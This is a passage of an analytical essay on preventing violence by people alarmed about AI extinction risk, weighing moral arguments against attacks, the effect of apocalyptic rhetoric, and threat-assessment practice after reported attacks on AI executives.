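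Spending on violence prevention is harder to justify with numbers. US regulators generally value a prevented death at more than $10 million. At that value, $3 million is worth spending if it has about a 30% chance of preventing one death, and $300,000 if the chance is about 3%. The two publicly known cases can't show whether any programme could reach either threshold. Prevented suicides would count too, but nobody knows how many there might be. Even if attacks are what made other people listen, advocates have good reason not to rest their whole case on preventing them.

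The argument from obligation does not depend on these calculations. Rodriguez opened the podcast by thanking people who do the work and saying that she and her colleagues would like to help where they can, which expresses care without relying on a forecast. The organiser who plans to interview families goes further, arguing that because the community deliberately encourages young people to leave careers, move cities and turn down safer paths, it should care about what happens to those who agree. Employers in dangerous trades accept a similar duty towards people they recruit.

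A duty that comes from recruitment is strongest towards the fellows, staff and students whom somebody actively persuaded to join. It is weaker towards a volunteer who turned up uninvited, and it barely covers a stranger who read the warnings online, even though the people who publish them want strangers to believe them.

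## The case for relying on moral argument and rules against violence

For years, people who dismiss the danger of AI have taunted those who warn of it by saying that anyone who really believed AI companies were about to kill everyone would be attacking them. Mowshowitz collected examples after the attack on Altman's home. One person asked Holly Elmore of PauseAI US why she was posting online instead of bombing a data centre. Another wrote that people who believe the warnings and stay peaceful "are cowards". A third found it incoherent to predict extinction while ruling out force against the people causing it.

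The taunt implies that believing the warnings commits a person to violence. If that were true, believers who accept violence would be dangerous and those who condemn it would be insincere, so nobody would need to listen to them. Some opponents of violence think the best prevention is to show people why belief doesn't commit them to it, and to back that argument with rules that exclude anyone who advocates or commits violence.

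Frightened people can fall for the taunt's logic too. According to the criminal complaint against Moreno-Gama, he thought he had to lead by example to show he was sincere. If the complaint is accurate, he tied sincerity to violence, as the taunters do.

That logic holds only if high enough stakes make killing permissible and the killing would avert the catastrophe without doing the cause more harm than good. The person deciding would also have to be a reliable judge of both.

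### Wrong whether or not it works

Mowshowitz rejects violence outright: "It would be immoral even if it were effective." Critics had complained that people worried about AI kept explaining why attacks would fail, as if they might approve of one that worked. He replies that they focus on effectiveness because it is less obvious, and nearly everyone already agrees that violence is immoral.

An unconditional rule against violence has a practical advantage over the belief that an attack would fail, because someone who holds back only for that reason may reconsider when a plan looks likely to succeed. But most people accept self-defence and some wars, which leaves open the route to violence that *Death and Desperation* warned about.

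Yudkowsky makes an exception for lawful force. In Time magazine in 2023 he called for an international ban on the most advanced AI, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. One critic whom Mowshowitz quotes concludes that anyone who accepts this must also accept smaller acts of violence. Within days of the attack on Altman's home, Yudkowsky answered that lawful force, at its best, is predictable and avoidable, because it comes from a short list of known sources and people can escape it by obeying rules they can learn. Nobody can avoid an attacker whose rules exist only in the attacker's head, he argued. A commenter made the same point in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the Time article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All*, writing that support for treaties "with teeth" doesn't make it "open season" on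 other extreme ideas.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers were not satisfied. One asked what people should do when the law fails to act. Another pointed to the English Parliament's war against Charles I, in which the rebels arguably followed the country's norms more closely than the king did. Yudkowsky's distinction does show that calling for a treaty is different from calling for arson. But it is less persuasive to someone who has already decided that governments have failed, and for that person the argument has to be about what an attack would achieve.

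### One attack does not stop the race

The companies in the AI race are in more than one country, and none of them depends on one person. Yudkowsky argues that if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, decided to shut the laboratory down, Google would replace him. If Google's founders closed it themselves, the researchers would go to competitors. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it would have bought.

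He also argues that partial success is worth much less here than in other causes. A campaigner who stops one coal-fired power station leaves the world slightly cooler than it would otherwise be. On Yudkowsky's view, stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of people, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. Only a worldwide ban would help, and no individual can impose one by force. He points to the people who feared nuclear war after 1945, who built a coalition and eventually an international system that slowed the spread of the weapons, rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove that they were afraid.

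In his best-known illustration, which is deliberately absurd, he says that killing puppies will not cure a child's terminal cancer, however certain the parent is of the diagnosis. A reader on LessWrong objected that this misrepresents how an attacker would probably think. Puppies have nothing to do with cancer, but Altman has some influence over the race, so an attacker may believe that removing him would gain time. Another reader warned that "violence doesn't help at all" is a stronger claim than "violence helps less than the alternatives", and that someone who spots the exaggeration may stop listening.

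Both readers have a point. Yudkowsky's own account allows for a short delay, and a person who expects the world to end in 2028 might value even a few months very highly. The argument that violence is futile is therefore not enough on its own, and the case against violence also has to include the harm it does.

### What violence costs the cause

PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct* calls violence "the quickest way to undermine our message". The group saw this happen within hours of the firebombing of Altman's home. Elmore told Goldman that she was flying to Washington to prepare a demonstration and meet members of Congress, but when she landed, reporters wanted to ask her about the attack. Other campaigners expect more serious harm. Governments could use attacks to justify crackdowns on dissent, or start to treat AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and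 cooperation with other countries harder. The environmental movement is overwhelmingly peaceful, but a small number of arsons and tree spikings brought the word "ecoterrorist" into common use.

Research on protest gives this argument moderate support. Stop AI's members liked to cite *Why Civil Resistance Works*, in which Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that non-violent campaigns had succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. But they studied mass movements that wanted independence or a change of regime, which differ from both a campaign to regulate an industry and an attack by one person.

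Orazani and colleagues tested this more directly in 2021 by pooling experiments in which people read news reports about peaceful or violent protests and then rated the protesters' cause. Peaceful protest raised support by 0.25 standard deviations, a small but clear effect. Violent protest changed it by −0.04, with a margin of error from −0.19 to 0.12, so the true effect could be zero. On these figures, violent protest fails to win the support that a peaceful protest would have won, but it may not turn people against the cause. That is weaker than Mowshowitz's claim that nothing hurts a cause more than violence, although none of these experiments could measure the effect of a crackdown.

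Events since April don't show lasting damage either. Coxon's warning reached its enormous audience five months after the attack, and Senator Ted Cruz was alarmed by the risk rather than by the people campaigning against it. The attack may have lost the movement support that nobody measured. Mowshowitz was more disturbed by the strangers on Instagram who cheered it, and he reads recent polls as showing that large parts of the public no longer firmly oppose political violence. Someone who sees that approval could decide that an attack would be popular, which is a good reason not to let the prohibition on violence rest entirely on public relations.

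Yudkowsky also tells young people who see themselves as humanity's defenders that those who taunt them want them to fight because they expect to gain from it. If violence threatened the AI industry, he says, its supporters would fear it and wouldn't encourage it. This probably overestimates how strategic some of the taunters are, since a few seem only to be making a point about consistency. But the argument may persuade a proud or angry reader who would ignore a lecture on ethics.

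### Why people should distrust their own reasons for violence

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that people should not trust the feeling that a terrible act would serve the common good. He observes that revolutionaries often sincerely believe they would rule better than the corrupt people in charge, then take power and become corrupt themselves. Evolution could have produced this pattern without any conscious plan, if ancestors who felt righteous while seizing power left more descendants. Feeling righteous would then be poor evidence that an act is right. He calls the human brain "corrupted hardware" and recommends rules such as "do not murder even for the good of the tribe".

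A rule against murder "unless it really benefits the tribe" would not stop someone whose judgement has failed, because the benefit would look real to them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that killing somebody for the greater good is right in one situation in a million, and that people in the other situations wrongly conclude that it is right one time in a thousand. Even if people recognize every case in which it is right, mistaken conclusions will outnumber correct ones by about a thousand to one. Somebody who reaches this conclusion should therefore put the chance that it is correct at about 0.1%, however convincing it feels. Higher stakes don't strengthen the case for killing, because they also make mistakes more harmful.

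Yudkowsky still counts this as reasoning about consequences, because the person weighs both what this particular act would do and what happens when humans follow a certain kind of argument.

Yudkowsky argued the same month that redoing the calculation with a discount for bias may not help, because the same brain does the second calculation and may corrupt that too. He was discussing what he calls ethical injunctions, which are rules that people keep even when their own reasoning favors an exception. He had also noticed that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always want to relax the rules rather than tighten them. He warns them to decide whether they are wiser than the rule before they are tempted to break it.

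Yudkowsky does not treat these rules as absolute, and his own example makes them harder to use against the taunt. In the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs sank a civilian ferry to keep a cargo of heavy water out of the German nuclear programme, killing eighteen people. Yudkowsky thinks that Germany very likely would not have built a bomb anyway, but "can't say a word against" the decision. A would-be attacker could see himself in that story, but the saboteurs were part of an Allied military operation in a declared war and had not each decided alone that the stakes justified breaking the rules.

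### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 1 April 2022, in the essay that gave the community the phrase "Death with Dignity". It takes the form of an April Fool's joke, but most readers took its pessimism as sincere. He wrote that humanity would almost certainly fail to control superintelligence, and suggested that people judge their work by how much it improves the odds of survival rather than by whether it would save the world. He measures "dignity" in log odds, a scale on which each doubling of the odds counts the same, so raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about as much as raising it from 1% to 2%. On that scale, a small, real improvement is worth making even when defeat looks likely, and nobody has to find the one act that would save everyone.

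Much of the essay is about what desperate people talk themselves into. Some people, when asked to rob a bank and give the money to the poor, see only that the poor would be richer and overlook the effects on trust, on the reputation of their cause, and on everyone else who has a cause. Yudkowsky advises such people to stop calculating consequences and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong. He also warns against plans that people defend by saying that everyone is doomed if the plan fails. People who accept one such plan usually accept another, and each one takes them further from reality.

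He applies the lesson to himself: "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." If an atrocity would not save the world, a person who expects the world to end has no more reason to commit one than anyone else. This is probably the community's most direct written answer to the taunt, because he grants the taunter's bleakest assumption and still rejects violence.

The essay is also very bleak. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the same forum, accepts Yudkowsky's estimate of the odds for the sake of argument but still finds the framing "demotivating and depressing". Another reader was in tears and suggested that the community offer guidance on coping with the idea that humanity is doomed. Others said the plain speaking had helped them, and one valued it for discouraging unethical acts "out of desperation". Yudkowsky anticipated that some people might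 react badly and admitted that he had failed to teach some of his admirers what he knew, but he published anyway, arguing that silence had not worked. A frightened person who reads the essay alone may remember only its despair and not its argument against violence.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even a community of sensible, well-meaning people has reason to worry about its least careful member. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed situations in which any one member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. Each person estimates the value of the step, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is in fact harmful, it goes ahead as soon as one person overestimates it badly enough. When each person has an independent probability *p* of making that mistake, the chance that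 at least one of *N* people does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose that 200 people each have a 1% chance of wrongly judging some drastic act to be justified. The chance that none of them makes this mistake is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one does is about 87%. To bring that down to 5%, each person's chance of error would have to fall to about one in 3,900.

Nobody in this model is selfish or unusually biased. It works like an auction in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize wins it and pays too much. Someone drawn to violence therefore has reason to ask why thousands of others who share the same fear, many of them better informed, have decided against it. It is much more likely that the one who disagrees is mistaken than that all the others are cowards, as the taunters say.

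Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. People can share their evidence before acting, or discount their own estimate on the assumption that it is the highest in the group. They can also leave the decision to a vote, a law or an established custom while still disagreeing with it, which Bostrom and colleagues summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought". This last remedy suits a ban on violence well, because a person can obey the ban and still believe that the world is about to end.

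The obvious objection is that progress often depends on people who refuse to conform. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against doing so. They reply that people may remember the successful dissenters and forget the rest, and that a fairer vote might have included the public. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, defends the dissenters and observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting. Coxon's public resignation was unilateral too, and a principle that condemned it would be a poor one. But a killing is different because others can answer or ignore a resignation letter but can't undo a death, and almost everyone affected by the killing would have voted against it.

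The 87% figure also assumes that people err independently. Members of the AI safety community read the same essays and talk to the same friends, so their mistakes are likely to be correlated. That lowers the chance of at least one error for any given *p*, but it raises the chance that several people make the same error.

### The rules in practice

PauseAI and Stop AI both forbid violence, and both count property damage as violence. Some campaigners would reserve the word for attacks on people, which are plainly worse. The case for the wider definition is that arson can kill people the arsonist never meant to hurt, that owners and police may respond to property damage with force, and that much of the public considers it violence regardless of what campaigners call it.

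The two groups differ over breaking the law. PauseAI's volunteers may not trespass, chain themselves to doors or block gates. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, describes its protests as people standing in one place and perhaps delivering a message. Protesters pledge to avoid physical and verbal aggression and not to provoke it in others. Under PauseAI's *Code of Conduct*, which covers online spaces as well as events, members should report breaches to a designated safeguarding contact. Its *Safeguarding Protocol* sets out how the group identifies and responds to harm, including on Discord, the platform where Moreno-Gama posted. Elmore told Goldman that her organisation also vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message.

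Stop AI calls itself a "non-violent civil resistance organization" and wants a permanent ban on AI that is smarter than humans. UnHerd likens its approach to that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, British climate groups known for disruptive protest. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* describes the group's plan for members to block OpenAI's entrances, go to trial and plead necessity, the legal defence that a person broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. Climate activists had tried the same defence with mixed results. If the defence succeeded, the group hoped to keep blocking the entrances without being punished.

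PauseAI's line is easier to apply, since a volunteer who is unsure can ask whether an act is legal. Stop AI's members have to accept that an emergency can justify breaking the law but not violence, and a would-be attacker could adopt the first part of that reasoning without the second. But blockaders wait for the police and submit their judgement to a jury, an outside check that a lone attacker avoids. Civil disobedience may also keep people involved who would find a legal demonstration useless. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that non-violent organising matters more after the attack because it will "give people something other than violence to do".

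Neither group's stance against violence restrained Kirchner. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that after he disappeared, PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began. The guide also notes that PauseAI had organised a protest with him the previous year. Excluding someone protects a group's reputation, but it leaves him just as angry, with fewer people around him to object if he considers violence.

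After April 2026 the community also enforced its norms in public. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Mowshowitz condemned the attack and also criticised his own side. He asked people to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", and to stop saying that the companies had brought violence on themselves. He approved of PauseAI's condemnation but disliked its claim to be the peaceful path that prevents such extremes, which he thought might inflame matters. He did not object to saying that superintelligence would kill everyone, which he regards as a claim about cause and effect, not an accusation.

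### People whom argument does not reach

Moral arguments and rules against violence assume that a person is still weighing reasons. Kirchner had helped lead a group that quoted the research on non-violence, so he probably knew the arguments for it, but he reportedly gave up on the principle anyway. Both PauseAI and Stop AI had told Moreno-Gama that they would not tolerate talk of violence. If his lawyer is right that he was psychotic, a better argument would probably have made no difference. Yudkowsky himself says that leaders can't expect to succeed every time, given how common mental illness is.

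Intelligent people who are not in crisis can ignore the argument too. *Ends Don't Justify Means* had been online for 14 years when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to effective altruism, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Within days of the collapse, members of the movement linked to the essay in posts that condemned committing fraud for good causes.

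The formula for the unilateralist's curse shows why this matters for prevention. Suppose 199 members of a group each have a one in 10,000 chance of deciding on violence, and one member, in the middle of a breakdown, has a one in two chance. The chance that somebody decides on violence is about 51%. Essays are good at persuading the 199, but even if they reduced the risk from those members to zero, the chance would still be 50%.

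Defenders of the approach can reply that the 199 will notice the exception. With a clear public norm, friends can recognise a remark about violence as a breach, when they might otherwise have taken it for dark humour or an unusually strong commitment to the cause. When Kirchner renounced non-violence, the members of Stop AI reported him without debating whether he might be right, and at least one other advocate telephoned the AI companies' security teams. A PauseAI moderator challenged Moreno-Gama over a single ambiguous message. In a group that admired violence, his friends might have encouraged him.

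This is a good answer, and it makes the norms worth defending even if they never persuade anyone in crisis. But friends can learn from a norm that something is wrong and still not know what to do next, and a strict norm can stop people from confiding in anybody. Someone frightened by his own violent thoughts and someone recruiting accomplices may ask a moderator the same question. A forum can ban advocacy of violence and still offer a private conversation to a person worried about what he might do. When Moreno-Gama asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, Stop AI answered correctly about the rule, but its account of the exchange doesn't mention anyone asking why he wanted to know.

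## The case that warnings of extinction cause the harm

Two days after the attack on Sam Altman's home, Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI, told "the doomers" to look at "what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who warns of an AI catastrophe. On Krishnan's view, counselling frightened people or arguing with them about violence comes too late, because the warnings have already done the damage.

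Someone who believes that everyone they love will be dead in three years has a motive for violence. If they also hear that a few named companies are responsible, they have a target, and if they hear that courts and legislatures have failed, they have a reason not to wait. None of these statements is a call for violence, but a listener who believes all of them needs to add very little to conclude that violence is justified.

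### What Stop AI said in public

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, collected the most detailed evidence for this view in Techdirt after Sam Kirchner disappeared. Stop AI's slogans included "Close OpenAI or We're All Gonna Die!" In October 2024 Kirchner said on a podcast that the group's members didn't care about their criminal records because everyone might be dead soon. He also wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. A month earlier his co-founder, Guido Reichstadter, had written that precautions in proportion to the danger would mean shooting many AI developers.

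Weiss-Blatt asked on Twitter in December 2024 whether the movement was creating "the next Unabomber", a reference to Theodore Kaczynski, who mailed bombs to scientists and executives for 17 years because he wanted to destroy modern technology. She asked this almost a year before Kirchner vanished, which makes her warning more impressive than the many diagnoses that came afterwards.

City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, also cited a protest at which someone dressed as an OpenAI robot pretended to shoot a handcuffed man, and a reference on Stop AI's website to preventing extinction "in 1-3 years". It argued that producing a "righteous assassin" takes a disaffected young man with a fixation, an ideology that makes the fixation seem moral, and friends who look away. It said Stop AI had supplied the ideology, but credited the group's members with refusing to look away, because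 they alerted the police.

This material leaves cause and effect unclear, because Kirchner himself wrote and spoke many of the words that supposedly radicalized him. He may have chosen bleak language because he was already in anguish. Matthew Hall and the other members heard the same slogans for months, but they reported him when he renounced non-violence.

Daniel Moreno-Gama encountered the warnings as a reader, so the link looks more direct in his case. According to the federal complaint, he carried a document referring to humanity's "impending extinction". But if he was in an acute mental health crisis, as his public defender has suggested, the warnings may have influenced his choice of target without causing his urge to attack somebody. In that case, quieter campaigning might only have changed who was in danger.

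### What the critics want changed

Weiss-Blatt considers the talk of imminent extinction misleading and dangerous, and wants people to confront how a group turns an abstract fear into threats. She quotes an earlier Techdirt article that asked for stronger condemnation of violence than PauseAI and Stop AI had offered. It also argued that the stress of expecting an apocalypse wears down people's ability to cope, which is close to the case for welfare support. City Journal asks people to notice the warning signs and pull back those who are considering violence, but does not ask for new wording.

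Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" but didn't identify which words to avoid. Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, makes a more specific request. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) writes that company leaders should be open about the risks but build their account "on facts and not fear".

These requests rest on different beliefs. Weiss-Blatt's is strongest if the warnings are false. Abrams's depends on whether calmer language would lower the risk of violence without hiding the truth. All of them assume that the current language raises that risk. Whether a warning is true doesn't determine whether it is dangerous, though people often argue as if settling one of these points settled the others.

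### Whether the warnings are true

Nathan Hamiel, who writes the blog Perilous Tech, thinks the warnings of extinction are false. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026), he calls Jacob Coxon's forecast "preposterous" and advises readers to ask anyone who predicts extinction exactly how it would happen. He complains that they usually answer that a powerful enough AI will work it out. He also cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which could not show in any of its scenarios that AI would definitely threaten humanity with extinction, but could not rule it out either.

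It is reasonable to ask how AI could cause extinction, and campaigners who can't answer should expect to lose listeners. But the probability of something we can't rule out isn't necessarily tiny, though Hamiel implies it is. He also says the chance that AI will disempower humanity is above zero, and a permanent loss of control would be an AI catastrophe too.

Hamiel suspects the companies of encouraging the fear because a technology powerful enough to kill everyone sounds like a good investment. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, apparently disagreed that fear is good for business. In April 2026 she told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and that OpenAI's "positive message" would win, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*.

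Even a slight risk of violence is a good reason to drop the warnings if they are false, but if they are true, silence could do far more harm. A warning that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save about 8,000 lives on average, counting only people alive today, whereas nobody died in the two publicly known cases. This is a reason to tell people about the danger, but it does not justify every way of telling them. A placard that accuses engineers of murder, for example, may not lower the chance of extinction at all.

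Defenders of the warnings add that nobody should judge a true statement by how its worst listener reacts. That standard would silence people who warn about nuclear war. It would also silence climate scientists, since City Journal itself compares Kirchner's circle to climate activists who swear off having children and idolize people who killed themselves in protest. A critic can answer that climate scientists have measurements, while people who forecast an AI catastrophe mostly have arguments. That difference is a reason to doubt the forecast, but it doesn't give people who already believe the forecast a reason to keep quiet.

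### The companies' own warnings

This language also comes from the leaders of AI companies. Platformer points out that Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk said in 2014 that AI developers were "summoning the demon".

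Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, found Altman's call for calm hollow because OpenAI had lobbied against SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed, and had backed an Illinois bill to shield the company from liability for some serious harms. He wrote that people who believe they can rein in the companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence.

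The language could still cause harm, and a forecast of extinction may be more frightening from somebody who is building the technology. But campaigners' silence would have a limited effect, because a reader who never opened PauseAI's website would still hear the warning from the chief executives of AI companies and, since the summer of 2026, from more than a thousand of their employees.

### Whether they make violence more likely

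The most relevant experiments tested much milder language than warnings of extinction. Before the 2010 American midterm elections, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe randomly assigned people to read one of two versions of the same political advertisement. One used violent metaphors, such as a candidate's promise to "fight hard" for the economy, and the other used neutral words such as "work hard". Participants then said whether they agreed with various statements, for example that the worst politicians should get a brick through the window. *Violent political rhetoric fuels violent attitudes* (Wadley, 2011) summarises the three experiments.

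| Participants | What they read | Whose support for violence rose |
|---|---|---|
| 412 adults across the US | Two advertisements by unnamed candidates | Aggressive people, especially young adults |
| 512 adults across the US | One advertisement | Aggressive young adults, with no significant effect on anyone else |
| 384 college students | An advertisement by a Republican or a Democrat | Aggressive students, whichever party the candidate belonged to |

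"Aggressive" here describes people who said, for instance, that they might hit someone if sufficiently provoked. Kalmoe reports that the metaphors "multiply" support for violence among them. In *A surprising number of Americans endorse violence against the government. Here’s why* (Good Authority, 2015), he wrote that even without the metaphors, the most aggressive people were 32 percentage points more likely to support violence than the least aggressive. He also wrote that people who doubted that elections make governments pay attention were 12 points more supportive than those with the most confidence in elections.

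The critics can fairly conclude that a word as weak as "fight" can affect a susceptible minority while leaving most people unmoved. However, Kalmoe measured opinions, and almost nobody who agrees with a survey statement about throwing bricks goes on to throw one. Some participants may not even have held the opinions they ticked. Ohio State University's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* describes interviews in which most people who had said yes to such questions had misunderstood them, for example by taking "force" to mean legal pressure. Such misreadings inflate the percentages but distort the comparison between the two versions less, because random assignment should have spread the confused participants evenly.

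It is harder to apply Kalmoe's findings about advertisements to a forecast of extinction. He tested metaphors of combat that targeted no person or group. "These people are murdering your family" is much more hostile than anything he tested, so his results are a reason to worry about Stop AI's worst language. They provide little evidence about the effect of a researcher calmly putting the odds of a catastrophe at 10%.

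Violent language may also change who stays in a movement. Kalmoe (2017) found that, among strong partisans, aggressive metaphors mobilized those with aggressive personalities and demobilized those low in aggression. If protest groups work the same way, a campaign full of war talk would gradually lose the calm members who might restrain the others. Stop AI still had such members in November 2025.

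### What extremism researchers find online

Abrams has also studied anti-technology material on social media for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), which publishes research on how extremists use the internet. Her *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), written in November, distinguishes people whose whole aim is to destroy AI or industrial society from extremists who add a hatred of technology to an existing cause, as some insurrectionary anarchists and eco-fascists do. She argues that the material may draw people towards either kind of violence, and cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults.

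The association fits the critics' argument, but it doesn't establish that fear produces the support. People who already approve of violence may be more fearful, or distrust of institutions may lead to both. Fear of technology is also much broader than fear of extinction, and eco-fascists who want to destroy machines probably didn't get the idea from papers about superintelligence. The Soufan Center (2026) analysed threats and anti-AI posts online. It traced the opposition mainly to worries about the economy, the environment and quality of life, and found that the most common threat was to sabotage data centres.

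Abrams compares apocalyptic talk about AI with the beliefs of Islamic State and of white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse. She argues that in both movements the approaching end suspends ordinary morality. That could also happen to someone who fears AI, but the comparison is limited. In ICCT's account of anti-technology extremism, the apocalypse replaces the existing order with a new one, which gives believers something to look forward to. People who expect AI to kill everyone expect nothing afterwards, and they are trying to prevent the catastrophe.

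Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans believed that they were living in the end times. That is about 100 million adults, almost all of whom have carried on with their normal lives. If apocalyptic belief leads to violence, other causes must contribute a great deal.

Some of that help has nothing to do with AI. According to *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026), Moreno-Gama was reportedly inspired by Luigi Mangione. A study described in *The “folk hero” narrative surrounding Luigi Mangione increased Democrats’ support for violence* (Dolan, 2026) suggests that Mangione's arrest increased approval of political violence among Democrats. *Political Violence in the US* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes social "scripts" that offer aggrieved young people a template for violence. The idea of attacking a chief executive was in the news for months before April 2026, so people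 could come across it without hearing a forecast of extinction.

The warnings probably add some risk among people who are already aggressive or unwell. Nobody has measured how much, and the experiments suggest that accusations of murder matter more than estimates of danger.

### The industry's talk of inevitability

Some researchers make the same complaint about the optimists. Combs (2026) reports in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, published in The National, that talk of AI adoption as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. Even without mentioning extinction, an executive who cheerfully promises that AI will transform every job and that nobody can stop it tells listeners that something enormous is about to happen to them and that their opinion doesn't matter.

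In *Beyond Misuse*, the political violence scholar Yannick Veilleux-Lepage expects grievances over AI to concern the economic order, the power of the state and institutions, and people's social and personal lives. In *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, Abrams (2026) thinks these grievances are more dangerous because nobody is clearly accountable for the harm AI does and because the technology develops much faster than anyone can regulate it.

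Two studies give the idea some support. In a survey of 1,202 people in the United Kingdom, described by Labroots (2026), telling respondents that AI will replace jobs reduced their trust in the political establishment. Monique Turner and colleagues surveyed 1,713 American adults around the 2024 presidential election, asking how angry they were about the election, on a scale from 0 to 100, and whether people like them had any say in what the government does.

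Dolan (2026) reports in *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored* that support for political violence rose steadily with anger among people who felt they had no say. Among people who thought the government listened, moderate anger was associated with slightly more support for violence, but extreme anger was not associated with more. Tolerance for violence was very low overall.

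Turner measured anger rather than fear and surveyed each person only once, so feeling ignored may result from hostility to the system as well as cause it. If the pattern holds for AI, the most dangerous part of a warning may be the claim that nobody in power will listen. Many Americans already believe something similar. Abrams cites a poll in which 31% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly.

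### Whether different words would help

A speaker can change some of the claims in a warning without lying. Calling engineers murderers implies that they intend to kill, which hardly anyone believes, so campaigners can drop the word without losing any information about the risk. A deadline of one to three years is more precise than the evidence allows, and a wide range of dates would be more accurate and less alarming.

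Somebody who puts the odds of extinction at 10% to 20%, as Geoffrey Hinton does, would be exaggerating if he chanted that AI will kill us all. Stating his estimate accurately would also make the warning calmer. Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast is far bleaker, and he can't soften it without misreporting what he believes, but he can still say what people might do about it.

Whether there is anything to do depends partly on politicians, so people who write leaflets can't provide the whole remedy themselves. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, campaigners would have struggled to show that legislators were listening. By June 2026 Abrams could point to an executive order on AI, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, and fourteen states considering a pause on new data centres. She wants policymakers to respond to the public's legitimate concerns about AI instead of treating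 anti-technology violence purely as a national security matter.

Researchers could use Kalmoe's design to test the recommended wording directly. They could give people who already worry about AI the same estimate of the danger, with or without an accusation against the companies, and with or without a realistic way to help. They could then compare how hopeless the readers felt and how far they approved of violence. The experiment would still not measure attacks, but it would show whether the wording changes either response.

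Asking people to stop talking also has risks. Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath, says many peaceful people voice genuine concerns about AI, including existential risk, and warns that condemning or repressing such concerns could feed extremism. The Lowy Institute draws a similar lesson from the Luddites, skilled workers who first asked for negotiation and legal protection. Some of them broke machines only after these efforts repeatedly failed. Deleting alarming material has drawbacks too. After Kirchner disappeared, a podcast host removed the interview in which he had talked about criminal records and attempted murder. This stopped new listeners from hearing it but also hid a record of Kirchner's thinking, which survives partly because Weiss-Blatt had downloaded a copy.

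Stop AI's shift to a more hopeful message may well make the group safer for newcomers, but it seems to have been another loss for Kirchner, who had built his life around the bleaker one. A group that softens its message needs to keep talking to the members who believed the old one.

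## The case for threat reporting and security

Judge Kenneth Wine put public safety first when he refused to release Daniel Moreno-Gama before trial, and some people would apply the same priority before an attack happens. In their view, therapy, a better argument or calmer news might help someone who may be about to hurt others, but these take time, and the people he might hurt haven't agreed to bear the risk in the meantime.

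A security team can also respond to threats without a theory of how fear of extinction affects people. In 2026 Anthropic received threats from a customer who wanted a refund and, allegedly, from a job applicant who thought the company had stolen his work. Therapy for AI safety researchers would not have reached either man, and softer wording on PauseAI's leaflets would not have addressed their grievances.

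### From a report to a plan

Threat assessment means judging from a person's conduct and circumstances whether they may attack, and acting to prevent an attack. It starts with a report, perhaps from a friend, a forum moderator or someone who received a letter from the person. An assessor then finds out what the person's grievance is, whether they have the means to act on it, and what has recently changed in their life. The assessor decides how urgent the case is, usually with incomplete information, and draws up a plan. For example, police might remove a weapon while relatives stay with the person and a doctor offers treatment.

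Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre (FTAC), which opened in 2006, combines security and care by putting police officers and psychiatric nurses in one office. "Fixated" describes someone whose preoccupation with a person, place or cause has become obsessive and irrational. The unit protects the royal family, members of parliament (MPs) and other public figures from people who act alone. *The Fixated Threat Assessment Centre* (James, Farnham and Wilson, 2014) describes its work from the inside. Nine police officers and four nurses, supervised by three psychiatrists and a psychologist, handled about a thousand referrals a year. Police and clinical staff both had to approve each decision.

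James and colleagues illustrate the method with an anonymised case. A 53-year-old man told his MP by email that "someone will have to die" unless the MP resolved his situation. Within two hours, FTAC's staff knew that he had a conviction for assault, had campaigned for years against a mobile phone mast, had recently unsettled the MP's staff and held a shotgun licence. They did not look for medical information at this stage. They went through a list of 38 risk factors, which they use as a reminder, not a formula, and rated the case as high concern that day.

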